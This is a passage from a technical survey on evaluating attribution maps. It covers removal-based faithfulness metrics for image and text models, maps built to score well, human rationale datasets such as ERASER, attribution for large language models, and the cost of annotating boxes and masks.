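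Nielsen and colleagues avoid removal. Their metric, EvalAttAI, adds a faint copy of the attribution map to the image, so that each pixel changes slightly in proportion to its score, and measures how far accuracy falls. The altered images look almost the same as the originals. However, a gradient is by definition the direction in which small changes affect the output fastest, so this test should favour gradient maps. Nielsen and colleagues expected the plain gradient to be the most faithful method for a related reason, and it performed best in their experiments. Small changes also don't show how the model behaves when a feature is missing, because a slightly altered road is still present in the image.

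### Retraining and the shape of the hole

Remove and retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, trains a new classifier on the altered images so that the test images resemble its training data. The researcher removes, say, the top-ranked 30% of pixels from every training and test image, trains the new classifier and measures its accuracy, then repeats this for other percentages. The faster the accuracy falls as more pixels are removed, the better the map. Several attribution methods performed close to random orderings on this test, according to Poolpol and colleagues.

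Nielsen and colleagues object that ROAR evaluates the map on a different model from the one it explains. In the six-region example, Map B correctly ranks the road first. But if the road is removed from every training photograph, a new classifier can learn to recognise cars from the body and wheels. If its accuracy hardly falls, Map B will get a bad score. ROAR therefore shows whether the removed parts contain information unavailable elsewhere in the photographs. The original model may or may not have needed that information.

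ROAR also needs class labels, both to train the new classifier and to measure its accuracy. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (Singh, Barsky and colleagues, 2026) adds that ROAR produces a score for a whole dataset and can't evaluate a single explanation. Newer metrics such as F-Fidelity remove only some of the relevant pixels and replace full retraining with a short round of fine-tuning. Singh and colleagues object that these metrics still alter the model that the map is supposed to explain.

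A less obvious problem is that the hole itself can reveal the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analysed this with mutual information, written I, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask that records which pixels were removed, and x′ the image after the replacement. A vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". Then

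I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side is the information about the class in the altered image, which limits how accurate a retrained classifier can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which ROAR is meant to measure. The second is the class information in the shape and position of the removed region. The third cancels some or all of the second if the removed region is hard to detect. If removed pixels get a special value such as pure black, the altered image reveals the mask, so the third term is zero and cancels none of the leaked information.

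Rong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. Suppose the two classes are equally common and the researcher uses a correct map to black out the whole object. The remaining pixels reveal nothing more about the class, so the first term is 0. The position of the black patch reveals the class, so the second term is 1 bit, and the third is 0. The total is 1 bit, which is enough for the new classifier to be right every time, so the correct map gets the worst possible result. With an invisible replacement, the third term would also be 1 bit and the total would be 0, so the new classifier could only guess, as it should when the map is correct.

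The leak has the opposite effect when the researcher removes the least relevant pixels first, because high accuracy then improves the map's score. This helps explain why the two orders often produce conflicting rankings. Rong and colleagues also found significant leakage from popular attribution methods on real data.

Rong and colleagues' alternative, remove and debias (ROAD), estimates the removed pixels from their surroundings and adds some noise, so the outline of the removed area is hard to detect. With ROAD, the two removal orders ranked the methods much more consistently. Retraining also no longer changed the results significantly, so they skipped it, which cut computation by up to 99% and allows the test to run on the original model.

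Still, ROAD cannot hide the mask completely. If the remaining pixels and the mask both depend on the class, they must share some information. The fill can also restore the removed evidence, since a patch cut from the middle of a road and blended with its surroundings will look like road again.

### Redundant evidence

Even a perfect replacement doesn't help when the model has more evidence than it needs. Suppose a different model gives the photograph a "car" score of 0.95 if either the body or the wheels are visible, and 0.05 otherwise. Removing either one alone leaves the score at 0.95, so a test that removes one region at a time would indicate that the model uses neither.

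Deletion removes regions cumulatively and insertion restores them cumulatively, but their results can still disagree completely. The table shows three orders for this model, whose output depends only on the body and the wheels.

| Order in the map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Body and wheels first | 0.275 | 0.875 |
| Body first, wheels last | 0.875 | 0.875 |
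| Body and wheels last | 0.875 | 0.275 |

The second map identifies one sufficient piece of evidence and misses the other. Insertion gives it the best possible score, while deletion gives it the worst, the same score it gives the map that puts the whole car last. Both scores are valid because insertion tests whether the top regions are enough for the prediction, and deletion tests whether the model can still make the prediction without them.

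Parts can also matter only in combination. Shanklin and colleagues give a lending example in which a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments and recent credit enquiries independently add 3 and 2.5 points. Replacing one factor at a time gives drops of 4, 4, 3 and 2.5, which total 13.5 although the four factors add only 9.5. The Shapley value, which averages a factor's effect over every order of replacement, splits the shared 4 points equally, 2 to each factor. Late payments and enquiries then have the largest values, so a notice that gives two reasons will name them, even though the applicant would lower the score most by correcting either of the other two factors.

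### Three criteria, three winners

Shanklin and colleagues argue mainly that faithfulness metrics can disagree even when the measurements are sound. Their paper has no experiments. They rewrite eight existing criteria in a common form with three components: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They then construct a model with four parts, whose score is 20 when all are present. Removing one part at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1.

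The table compares three explanations of this model. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the attributions and these four drops. Sufficiency is the fall in score when only the two highest-ranked parts remain, and comprehensiveness is the fall when those two are removed.

| Attributions for parts 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
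|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation is best on each criterion. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any one part, but keeping only its top two parts preserves just 1 of the 20 points. The third has the largest errors when one part is removed, but removing its top two parts together lowers the score by 19 points. The rankings differ because the parts interact. In an additive model, such as the original six-region formula, an explanation that listed the true weights would be best on all three criteria.

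Shanklin and colleagues consider "faithful" an incomplete requirement, because an attribution map can be read as a prediction of what happens when each part changes, as a list of parts the model can't do without, or as a list of parts that are enough on their own. The metric should depend on how the explanation will be used. A developer who wants to know whether a classifier could work without the road needs a different test from one who wants to know whether the road alone would be enough. The constructed case does not show how often real metrics conflict, but Klein and colleagues found that faithfulness metrics often disagreed on images, which suggests that conflict is common.

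The choice of class can also affect a ranking. Poolpol and colleagues averaged the Grad-CAM maps for the three possible diagnoses, using absolute gradients, to make them comparable with attention maps, which are the same for every class. Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than either attention method (0.407 and 0.413). At least part of Grad-CAM's original lead therefore came from explaining a specific class.

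### Maps built to score well

Poppi and colleagues designed ADCC to catch Fake-CAM, a map that keeps all but one pixel and still gets the best average drop. Domeniconi and colleagues then defeated ADCC with HalfCAM, a map that is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1, so rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 leaves it unchanged.

HalfCAM scores well on ADCC because each part of the metric is easy to satisfy. Its map doesn't depend on the image, so the map for the masked photograph matches the original and coherency is 1. Complexity is only 0.5. Multiplying the photograph by the map only darkens it, and many classifiers will still recognise the object. If the average drop were 0.10, ADCC would be 3 / (1/1 + 1/0.5 + 1/0.9) = 0.73, close to the 0.76 that Poppi and colleagues measured for Grad-CAM++ with VGG16.

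Domeniconi and colleagues tested HalfCAM and two other trivial maps on 1,000 ImageNet images with four networks. HalfCAM's average drop and ADCC were comparable with those of real methods, but ROAD gave all three trivial maps low scores. They therefore propose ARCC, which replaces average drop in ADCC with ROAD. ROAD depends only on the order of the pixels, but the other two components make ARCC sensitive to their values too. On artificial images where the right answer was known, average drop agreed with it less than any other metric they tested.

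Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues no longer report average drop or average increase, citing a published critique of both. In *SL-CBM*, Zhang and colleagues still report them but prefer average gain, which measures how much the model's confidence rises when it is given the masked image. Fake-CAM scores badly on average gain because it hardly changes the image. The metric is also informative for real methods. The class maps of one rival model had an average drop of only 0.63%, compared with 3.68% for SL-CBM, which would normally be a clear win for the rival. But their average gain was also tiny, at 0.65% compared with 13.58%. Masking seems to have had little effect on the rival model's output in either direction, as would happen with a map that covered nearly the whole image.

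Fake-CAM and HalfCAM were demonstrations, but researchers also train explanation methods on the metrics themselves. Singh and colleagues first define a metric called minimality-sufficiency integration (MSI), intended to reward compact maps and to cope with redundant evidence. A threshold divides the map into relevant and irrelevant pixels. The base score combines two differences in the classifier's accuracy: between showing only the relevant pixels and showing only the rest, and between gradually revealing the relevant pixels and gradually hiding them. Then

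MSI = base score − share of the image above the threshold

They also train a small network, LAX, to produce maps that do well on MSI. They attach it to a classifier whose weights stay fixed, and the classifier runs on the image multiplied by LAX's map. Training rewards LAX when the classifier still gives the correct label and the map is concentrated on few pixels. The table shows results on the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

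| Measure | Better when | LAX | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | higher | 0.739 | 0.637 |
| Deletion | lower | 0.581 | 0.384 |
| MSI base score | higher | 0.345 | 0.374 |
| Share of image above threshold | lower | 0.337 | 0.599 |
| MSI | higher | 0.007 | −0.225 |

LAX wins on MSI only because its maps are smaller, since its base score is slightly lower than Grad-CAM's. It loses clearly on deletion. Singh and colleagues suggest that these photographs contain several informative regions, so the classifier can still succeed after losing the one LAX found. Their results on artificial images of single digits support this, because LAX beats Grad-CAM on deletion there too, 0.142 to 0.250. But the training objective would produce the same pattern, because it rewards small, sufficient maps and doesn't penalise LAX for leaving out other evidence.

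Both MSI and the training of LAX use class labels, despite the "without ground-truth" in the paper's title. When the classifier is wrong, LAX is therefore trained to find pixels that would lead to the correct label, but a user would probably want to know what led to the wrong one.

Even after training, a high score shows that the pixels LAX keeps are enough for the classifier to recognise an object such as a car, at least when everything else is dark. The score is much weaker evidence that LAX explains the classifier better than Grad-CAM does, because only LAX was trained for the test. Singh and colleagues also choose the threshold for each model and dataset by searching for the value with the highest MSI, which inflates the score further.

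A network trained on a metric can also learn to exploit the metric's weaknesses. If it sees the whole image, it could learn to draw masks whose shape signals the class. Rong and colleagues cite earlier work that found this kind of leak in networks trained to produce explanations. The low resolution of LAX's maps probably makes such a signal harder to draw, but Singh and colleagues do not test for it.

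The most useful evidence about a trained method comes from tests that were not used in its training. Møller and colleagues, who trained their method to maximise insertion, also tested how much its maps change when the input changes slightly, and whether they change when the model's weights are randomised. The method did well on the first test and passed the second. Neither test removes pixels, so a good result cannot come from exploiting a convenient replacement value. The method also did well on a third test, which looks for the smallest set of pixels whose deletion changes the prediction, but this result is weaker evidence because the test is closer to what the method was trained to do.

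## Marked rationales and word removal in language work

In language work, an attribution map can be checked against a rationale, the words or sentences that an annotator marked as support for a label. A rationale is closer than a mask to what the map should show, but it still reflects the evidence the annotator used, which may differ from the evidence the model used.

### Seven datasets in one format

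Researchers used to test explanations of text models on different datasets with different measures, so their results were hard to compare. To fix this, DeYoung and colleagues built ERASER by converting seven existing datasets to one format consisting of a text, a label and a marked rationale. The table shows the average text length in tokens (words and punctuation marks), the share of the training text that annotators marked, and how well people agreed on what to mark. Agreement is given as an F1 score (explained below), where 1 is perfect.

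| Dataset | What the model decides | Length | Share marked | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome in a clinical trial | 4,761 | 1.3% | not measured |
| BoolQ | whether the answer to a question is yes or no | 3,583 | 6.6% | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | whether a review is positive or negative | 774 | 9.4% | 0.80 |
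| FEVER | whether a text supports or refutes a claim | 327 | 20.0% | 0.87 |
| MultiRC | whether a proposed answer to a question is true | 303 | 17.4% | 0.75 |
| CoS-E | which of five answers is right | 28 | 26.6% | 0.65 |
| e-SNLI | whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 16 | 27.3% | 0.80 |

### One sentence, two rationales

ERASER measures agreement with the annotator in three ways. Token F1 compares individual tokens. Precision is the share of the method's tokens that the annotator also marked, recall is the share of the annotator's tokens that the method found, and

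token F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

IoU F1 compares whole passages and counts a passage as found if its IoU with an annotated passage is more than 0.5. The third measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), is for methods that score every token. It is higher when a method ranks marked tokens above unmarked ones, much as pixel average precision is for masks.

The two removal measures need no marked text for the comparison. Let p(x) be the model's probability for its predicted class on the text x, and let r be the rationale. Then

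comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, meaning the model's prediction depended on it, and low sufficiency, meaning it was nearly enough by itself to produce that prediction.

Take the sentence "This festival favourite is warm and funny" and an invented classifier:

probability of "positive" = 0.50 + 0.25 × festival + 0.12 × funny + 0.08 × warm

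Each word counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if not, so the full sentence scores 0.95. A human annotator marks "warm and funny". The model's rationale consists of the two words with the largest weights, "festival" and "funny". The classifier might have learned to rely on "festival" because most festival films in its training data had good reviews.

| Measure | Better when | Human rationale | Model-derived rationale |
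|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | higher | 1 | 0.40 |
| IoU F1 | higher | 1 | 0 |
| Comprehensiveness | higher | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Sufficiency | lower | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The model-derived rationale gets an IoU F1 of 0 because "funny" is only a third of the passage "warm and funny". It does better on the removal measures with two words than the human rationale does with three. A map that ranked all seven words by their weights would describe this classifier perfectly but have an AUPRC of 0.53.

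Comprehensiveness and sufficiency always add up to 0.45 for this additive classifier, so the two metrics can't disagree about which of two rationales is better. They can disagree when a model's output depends on interactions between words, as in the case constructed by Shanklin and colleagues.

ERASER applies the removal measures to a method that scores every token by treating the top-ranked tokens as the rationale. The simplest version takes as many tokens as people marked on average in that dataset, so it still needs annotations to set the length. A second version avoids this by averaging results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

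DeYoung and colleagues used the second version to compare three ways of scoring tokens on the same trained model: gradients, LIME, and attention weights, which the network uses to combine information from different words. Attention had the highest AUPRC on five of the seven datasets, while LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six. The table shows one dataset where the two kinds of measure conflict and one where they mostly agree.

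| Method | Movies, AUPRC | Movies, compr. | Movies, suff. | e-SNLI, AUPRC | e-SNLI, compr. | e-SNLI, suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.416 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

LIME computes its scores by removing words and measuring how the output changes, so it has the same kind of advantage on word-removal tests that RISE has on deletion. But that advantage can't explain why LIME's scores also match human-marked rationales best on e-SNLI.

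### Why marking evidence is harder than drawing a box

A text can contain several passages that each prove the same point, whereas a car in a photograph usually has one correct outline. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, give an example from FEVER, the claim that Joan Crawford had four marriages. One sentence of the document states that she married four times, and the next explains that three marriages ended in divorce and the last with her husband's death. Either sentence supports the claim, so a model that uses one gets no credit if the annotator marked only the other. Glockner and colleagues therefore compare a model's choice with the annotated rationale most similar to it.

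MultiRC has the opposite difficulty. To answer the question of what we see when we see lightning, a reader needs one sentence saying that electrons are discharged and another saying that the discharge is what we see as lightning. Neither sentence is evidence without the other, yet token F1 gives partial credit for finding only one.

Glockner and colleagues also show that models that are faithful by design can differ greatly in how well they agree with annotators. Their model reads each sentence separately with the claim, picks the one that gives the most confident answer, and bases its prediction on that sentence alone. On FEVER, its choices had an F1 of 79.7% against the annotations when it was trained only on labels, and 91.9% when it was also trained on marked rationales. Its accuracy rose only from 90.1% to 90.7%. Both versions used only the chosen sentence from the document to make the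 prediction, so the 12-point gain in F1 does not reflect greater faithfulness.

Annotators also differ in how much they mark. If one marks "funny" and another "warm and funny", they agree about the review, but their marks count as a mismatch under IoU F1. The agreement figures in ERASER may be somewhat too high, because for three of the datasets DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with a majority vote that included that annotator. The film reviews had two annotators, so a majority presumably means that both marked the word, which would explain the recall of 0.99. The precision was 0.69, which suggests that about three in ten words marked by one person were not marked by the other.

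Annotators agree more when they know which argument to look for. In *LiTEx* (2025), two people read 201 e-SNLI items, each with a written explanation of its label, and highlighted the words that fitted the explanation. Their highlights had an IoU of 0.889 with each other, but 0.659 and 0.712 with the original e-SNLI highlights.

Hate speech is harder, because people disagree about the label as well as the words that justify it. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. On 20,000 English posts, alpha was 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the marked words. On 7,000 Portuguese comments about politicians, marked by two experts, it was 0.75 for the labels and 0.62 for the words.

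A researcher with several sets of marks has to choose a reference: the words most annotators marked, the words any annotator marked (the union), or a graded value for each word. Many hate speech models are trained on the marks, so the choice affects the model as well as the score. Muscato and colleagues trained one design on the majority's marks and got an IoU F1 of 0.141 and an AUPRC of 0.745 on the English posts. Training it on the union gave 0.495 and 0.239, so the two agreement measures rank the models in opposite order. They conclude that evaluation favours references that preserve disagreement. Their Portuguese results support this less well, because the model with the best agreement scores there was trained on majority marks.

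Rationales can also leave out evidence. The original annotators of the film reviews, for example, didn't have to find all of it. When DeYoung and colleagues asked for exhaustive marks on 50 validation reviews, annotators marked 19.1% of the text, compared with 7.45% for the ordinary marks on the validation set. For the clinical trials, the share rose from 1.4% to 4.5%. A method that found all the evidence in a film review might therefore have a precision of only about 0.4 against the ordinary marks. *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of datasets with explanations, warns against using incomplete marks to score explanations meant to be complete. It also recommends that researchers publish their annotation instructions word for word.

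The words annotators mark can depend as much on their instructions as on the text. In e-SNLI, if the second sentence neither followed from the first nor contradicted it, annotators could highlight words only in the second. A model that compared both sentences would lose points for highlighting words in the first. Some labels also have no words to mark. A comment is harmless because it contains no insult, just as a handwritten 3 is recognisable partly by a missing stroke.

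### Human rationales under removal tests

In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) found that human rationales often scored poorly on removal measures. Rationales that were a sound stand-in for the model's evidence should score well. The tests covered six datasets, four from ERASER, and models ranging from logistic regression to RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer. With RoBERTa, comprehensiveness was between 0.3 and 0.5. The film reviews had the second-highest value, although their annotators had not looked for all the evidence.

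Four of their examples show how low scores arise. The table gives the fall in the model's probability, calculated from their scores, when the model is given only the rationale (sufficiency) and when it is given everything except the rationale (comprehensiveness).

| Text | Rationale | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim about an album's release year | omits the album's title | 0.995 | 0.224 |
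| Comment with two insults | marks only one | 0 | 0.001 |
| A man "sits" on a couch; the man is "laying" down | the two verbs | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Friendly comment | empty | 0.029 | 0 |

Carton and colleagues blame the annotators for the first two and the metrics for the other two. For the man on the couch, though, the sufficiency score seems right as a measure of faithfulness. A person can see the contradiction from the two verbs, but this model could not detect it from them, so the verbs alone do not explain its prediction. The metric fails more clearly on the friendly comment, because the model predicts "no attack" even for an empty text, which makes an empty rationale look almost perfectly sufficient.

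Human rationales scored better on comprehensiveness with more accurate models. But on five of the six datasets, they were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model, than for logistic regression or a random forest. One possible reason for both results is that when a model's confidence starts lower, it can't fall as far.

### What removal does to a sentence

Removing a word can add evidence as well as take it away. Deleting "not" from "the film is not funny" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, so the model's output may change because the text now supports the other label, rather than because evidence is missing. Other removals leave broken grammar, as in "this is warm and". Text that looks strange to a person is a problem only if it affects the model, but a model trained on ordinary sentences may well react badly to fragments, much as an image model may react badly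 to a photograph with grey holes.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five kinds of removal:

- deleting the token, so that the text gets shorter
- putting a special mask token in its place
- setting the numbers that represent the token to zero
- blocking the network's attention to the token
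- averaging the prediction over replacement words that a language model considers likely

They trained two transformers, BERT and RoBERTa, ten times each on two datasets, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. Every method removed the same tokens, so a larger fall in accuracy indicated that the replacement disturbed the model more. The mask token and blocked attention did best. On snippets of film reviews, for example, deletion was up to 4.7 percentage points worse than blocked attention with RoBERTa, and zeros were up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token with BERT. Averaging over likely words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

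The poor result for likely words is surprising, because averaging over what could have been there is the approach with the best theoretical support. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) had proposed it for single words. For each candidate word w,

p(class without word i) = sum over w of p(class with w in position i) × p(w given the other words)

where BERT supplies the likelihood of each w. With one gap in a sentence, the surrounding words limit the possibilities. When 80% of the words are missing, the language model has to invent most of the text, and the invented words may point to the wrong label. Hase and colleagues do not test this explanation.

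They also dispute the usual complaint that nobody can tell what caused a fall in confidence on unfamiliar inputs. For one trained model, they reply, replacing the words clearly caused the change in output. They object instead that the size of the change may depend on things the model never learned from data. Suppose a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and a researcher tests it by replacing the word with a mask token. The model never saw that token in training for this task, so its answer depends largely on its starting weights and training settings. Another training run could give a different answer and therefore a different explanation, whereas readers expect an explanation to show what the model learned.

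As a remedy, they add a copy of each training text with most of its tokens removed at random, keeping the original label. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with missing words. It also nearly eliminated the differences among the kinds of removal they retested.

The training changed the removal scores considerably. Hase and colleagues used a search that tries many random sets of words and keeps the best-scoring one. With the training, the search's comprehensiveness fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points on the question-answering dataset BoolQ, and its sufficiency worsened from −1.5 to 15.4 on SNLI, the dataset behind e-SNLI. Models without the training had looked easier to explain, probably because it is easier to find words whose removal pushes them to an extreme answer. The same search had better sufficiency than LIME in nine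 of ten comparisons, so a good score can also come from trying enough combinations.

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) greatly inflated a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary test texts. This is possible because both scores depend on the model's output for incomplete texts, which a normal accuracy test never includes.

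### Scores from different models

Removal scores can differ between models even when every explanation is correct. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two additive models that each read four words. The first has weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the second has weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and both explanations list the true weights. Removing the words one by one, most important first, gives average drops of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. The second model gets the higher comprehensiveness score only because it relies on fewer words.

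Interactions between words also affect the best possible comprehensiveness score. In an example from Edin and colleagues, it is 0.60 for a model that needs only one word from each of two pairs and 0.925 for a model that needs both words of each pair. On short Yelp reviews, the best possible score was around 0.3 for one real model and around 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that had compared such scores across models.

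Their correction places each score between the lowest and highest that any removal order could achieve on that model and text:

normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Both additive models then score 1. Finding the limits exactly requires testing every order, about 479 million for 12 words. For longer texts, a search that keeps only the most promising partial orders replaces the exact test. It took about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens.

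On longer Yelp reviews, normalisation substantially changed the ranking of models by sufficiency (rank correlation of 0.47 between the old and new orders) but hardly changed the ranking of attribution methods within each model (0.97). Someone who only wants the best attribution method for one model can therefore usually skip normalisation.

Carton and colleagues use a correction that takes less computation, with just one extra run on an empty text. They divide comprehensiveness by the total fall from the full text to the empty one. In the festival example that fall is 0.45, so the human rationale scores 0.20 / 0.45 = 0.44 and the model-derived one scores 0.82. On FEVER, human rationales had seemed much more comprehensive for refuted claims than for supported ones. The correction largely removed this difference, which suggests that the difference came from the model's default answer.

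### Large language models

Most large language models are autoregressive, meaning they write text one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it. This creates new difficulties for word removal. Deleting a word shifts the position of every later token and can change how the software splits the text into tokens, so *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) leaves the text intact and blocks attention to the chosen tokens.

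The output is also a text instead of a class. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) handles this on six models by keeping the original response fixed while testing changes to the prompt. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) instead lets the model write a new response without the selected sentences, and a second network judges whether the new response still supports the original statement. This test has limited power because a model can often write plausible text from memory. If it can recall a person's biography that way, removing the sentence it was given may change little.

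The removal measures still disagree on larger models. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), the paper's own method had the best average comprehensiveness-type score on Llama-3.1-70B, but other methods did better on sufficiency. Results also depend on how words are replaced. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses another model to generate natural altered texts. Results were consistent across different generators but not across other ways of replacing tokens.

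Researchers disagree about whether a mask token solves the problem. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) changes "He is a green hand", meaning a beginner, to "He is a [MASK] hand", and describes this as free of out-of-distribution artefacts. That seems too optimistic for models that never learned what the token means. GPT-2 has no mask token, so Edin and colleagues had to use its end-of-text token. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023), models that had a mask token but were fine-tuned only on complete texts did worse on fully masked texts than a rule that always picks the most common class. Including masked texts in the fine-tuning solved this without reducing normal performance, although training took roughly twice as long.

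In August 2026, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues turned this into a general requirement in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They call an attribution faithful only if it predicts, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes after an intervention such as removing a word, and only if the model's training covered that intervention. By this standard, a removal test on an ordinary autoregressive model is invalid, however large the effect, because the model never learned to treat any token as missing information.

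Their model, Steerling-8B, learns to reconstruct masked tokens throughout its training, so it has seen masks in every position. Madsen and colleagues report that its average benchmark results are within about 10% of those of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing. That makes the requirement look practical for new models, but it doesn't help anyone who needs to explain an existing one.

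Training on masks also solves only part of the problem. A model that has learned to reconstruct missing words may guess "funny" from "warm and", so masking "funny" will have little effect even if the model used it. Steerling-8B's word attributions come from integrated gradients, which follow a path of blends between the mask and the actual word. Madsen and colleagues describe these blends as states the model was trained on, but the training they describe uses whole words and whole masks, so the blends seem not to meet their own requirement.

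Researchers also use removal to test whether language models' answers depend on the reasoning that many of them write first. Some tests cut off, corrupt or paraphrase the whole reasoning, while others target individual steps (*Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, 2026). Deleting one step can make it look unimportant when it isn't. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), changes to single steps produced negative results, which the paper attributes to redundancy, since the model could recover the answer from the other steps. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) adds that a model may detect the gap and compensate. Editing the text can also exaggerate a step's importance. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) compared text edits with direct changes to the internal activations of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and found that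 88.2% of the steps affected the answer in the text test but only 76.9% did in the activation test.

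## Annotation costs and how often each kind of metric is used

People often say that removal-based metrics are popular because they need no annotations. This can be the main reason only if annotations are expensive or unavailable and researchers use removal more often than comparison with annotations. Published annotation times and literature surveys can be used to check both conditions.

### What a box or a mask costs

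Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, drew ImageNet's boxes. *Crowdsourcing Annotations for Visual Object Detection* (Su, Deng and Fei-Fei, 2012) describes how the job was split among three workers. One draws a box, another checks that it is tight, and a third checks whether any object of the same category still lacks a box. The median times for these steps were 25.5, 9.0 and 7.8 seconds, or about 42 seconds in total. The mean total was 88 seconds because a minority of workers took very long, possibly with breaks.

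The checkers accepted only 62.2% of the boxes. Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues (2017), in *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation*, calculate that redrawing the rest raises the median time for drawing and checking a box from 34.5 to 55 seconds (34.5 / 0.622). Drawing is slow, they explain, because the corners of a box usually lie outside the object, so the worker has to guess where a corner belongs and then adjust it. In their alternative, extreme clicking, the worker clicks on the object's highest, lowest, leftmost and rightmost points. This took 7 seconds per box on PASCAL VOC photographs, and the boxes were as good as the dataset's original ones.

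*The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) describes a much larger collection in which annotators drew 90% of the boxes this way. They took an average of 7.4 seconds per box, compared with 25.5 seconds for the drawing step in ImageNet. The 7.4-second average presumably leaves out training, in which each annotator drew 800 practice boxes.

Masks take longer to draw. Lin and colleagues needed more than 22 hours of work per 1,000 masks for COCO, or about 79 seconds each. At that rate, tracing all 2.5 million objects takes 55,000 hours. Before that, workers spent about 30,000 hours finding and marking the objects, and afterwards three to five other people judged each mask. For SBD, another collection of masks, researchers merged five people's outlines of each object, which brought the total to 315 seconds per object.

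In medicine, the annotator usually has to be an expert, and a scan can consist of many slices:

- In *Segmentation-based quantitative measurements in renal CT imaging using deep learning*, a radiologist took 25.8 minutes on average to outline the kidneys in one CT scan.
- In *CervSpineNet*, two trained annotators and a spine surgeon outlined the bony projections at the back of the neck on X-rays. Tracing took 72 seconds per image on average, and the whole process, including conversion to a mask, took about 210 seconds.
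- In *On the construction of a large-scale database*, nuclear medicine physicians outlined areas of poor blood flow on lung scans from 1,500 studies. They spent 3.5 minutes per case on average, with a median of 1.7, and 82.5 hours altogether. The title describes the annotation as AI-assisted, so drawing everything by hand may take longer.

The table converts these times into hours of work for 1,000 objects or cases.

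| Annotation | Time for one | Hours for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet box, with both checks | 42 s (median), 88 s (mean) | 12 to 24 |
| Open Images box, drawing only | 7.4 s | 2 |
| COCO mask, tracing only | 79 s | 22 |
| SBD mask, five outlines merged | 315 s | 88 |
| Neck X-ray, with conversion to a mask | 210 s | 58 |
| Lung scan | 3.5 min | 58 |
| Kidney CT scan | 25.8 min | 430 |

Annotating everyday photographs takes little time by the standards of machine learning research. Samek and colleagues used about 5,000 images per dataset. Drawing boxes for that many images, with one object each, would take 60 to 120 hours with the ImageNet procedure, or about 10 hours with extreme clicking and no checks. Making the explanation maps can take longer. Zhang and colleagues left out layer-wise relevance propagation for one of their networks because making its maps for COCO would have taken more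 than 950 hours on a single machine.

Annotation also only has to be done once. Anyone can then use the boxes to score any number of maps from any number of models, whereas a removal-based metric needs new runs of the model for every map. The time annotation takes is a much stronger objection for medical scans. A thousand kidney scans would take a radiologist 430 hours, or nearly eleven working weeks. But a test set can be far smaller, and the one in the kidney study had 18 scans.

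### Boxes that already existed

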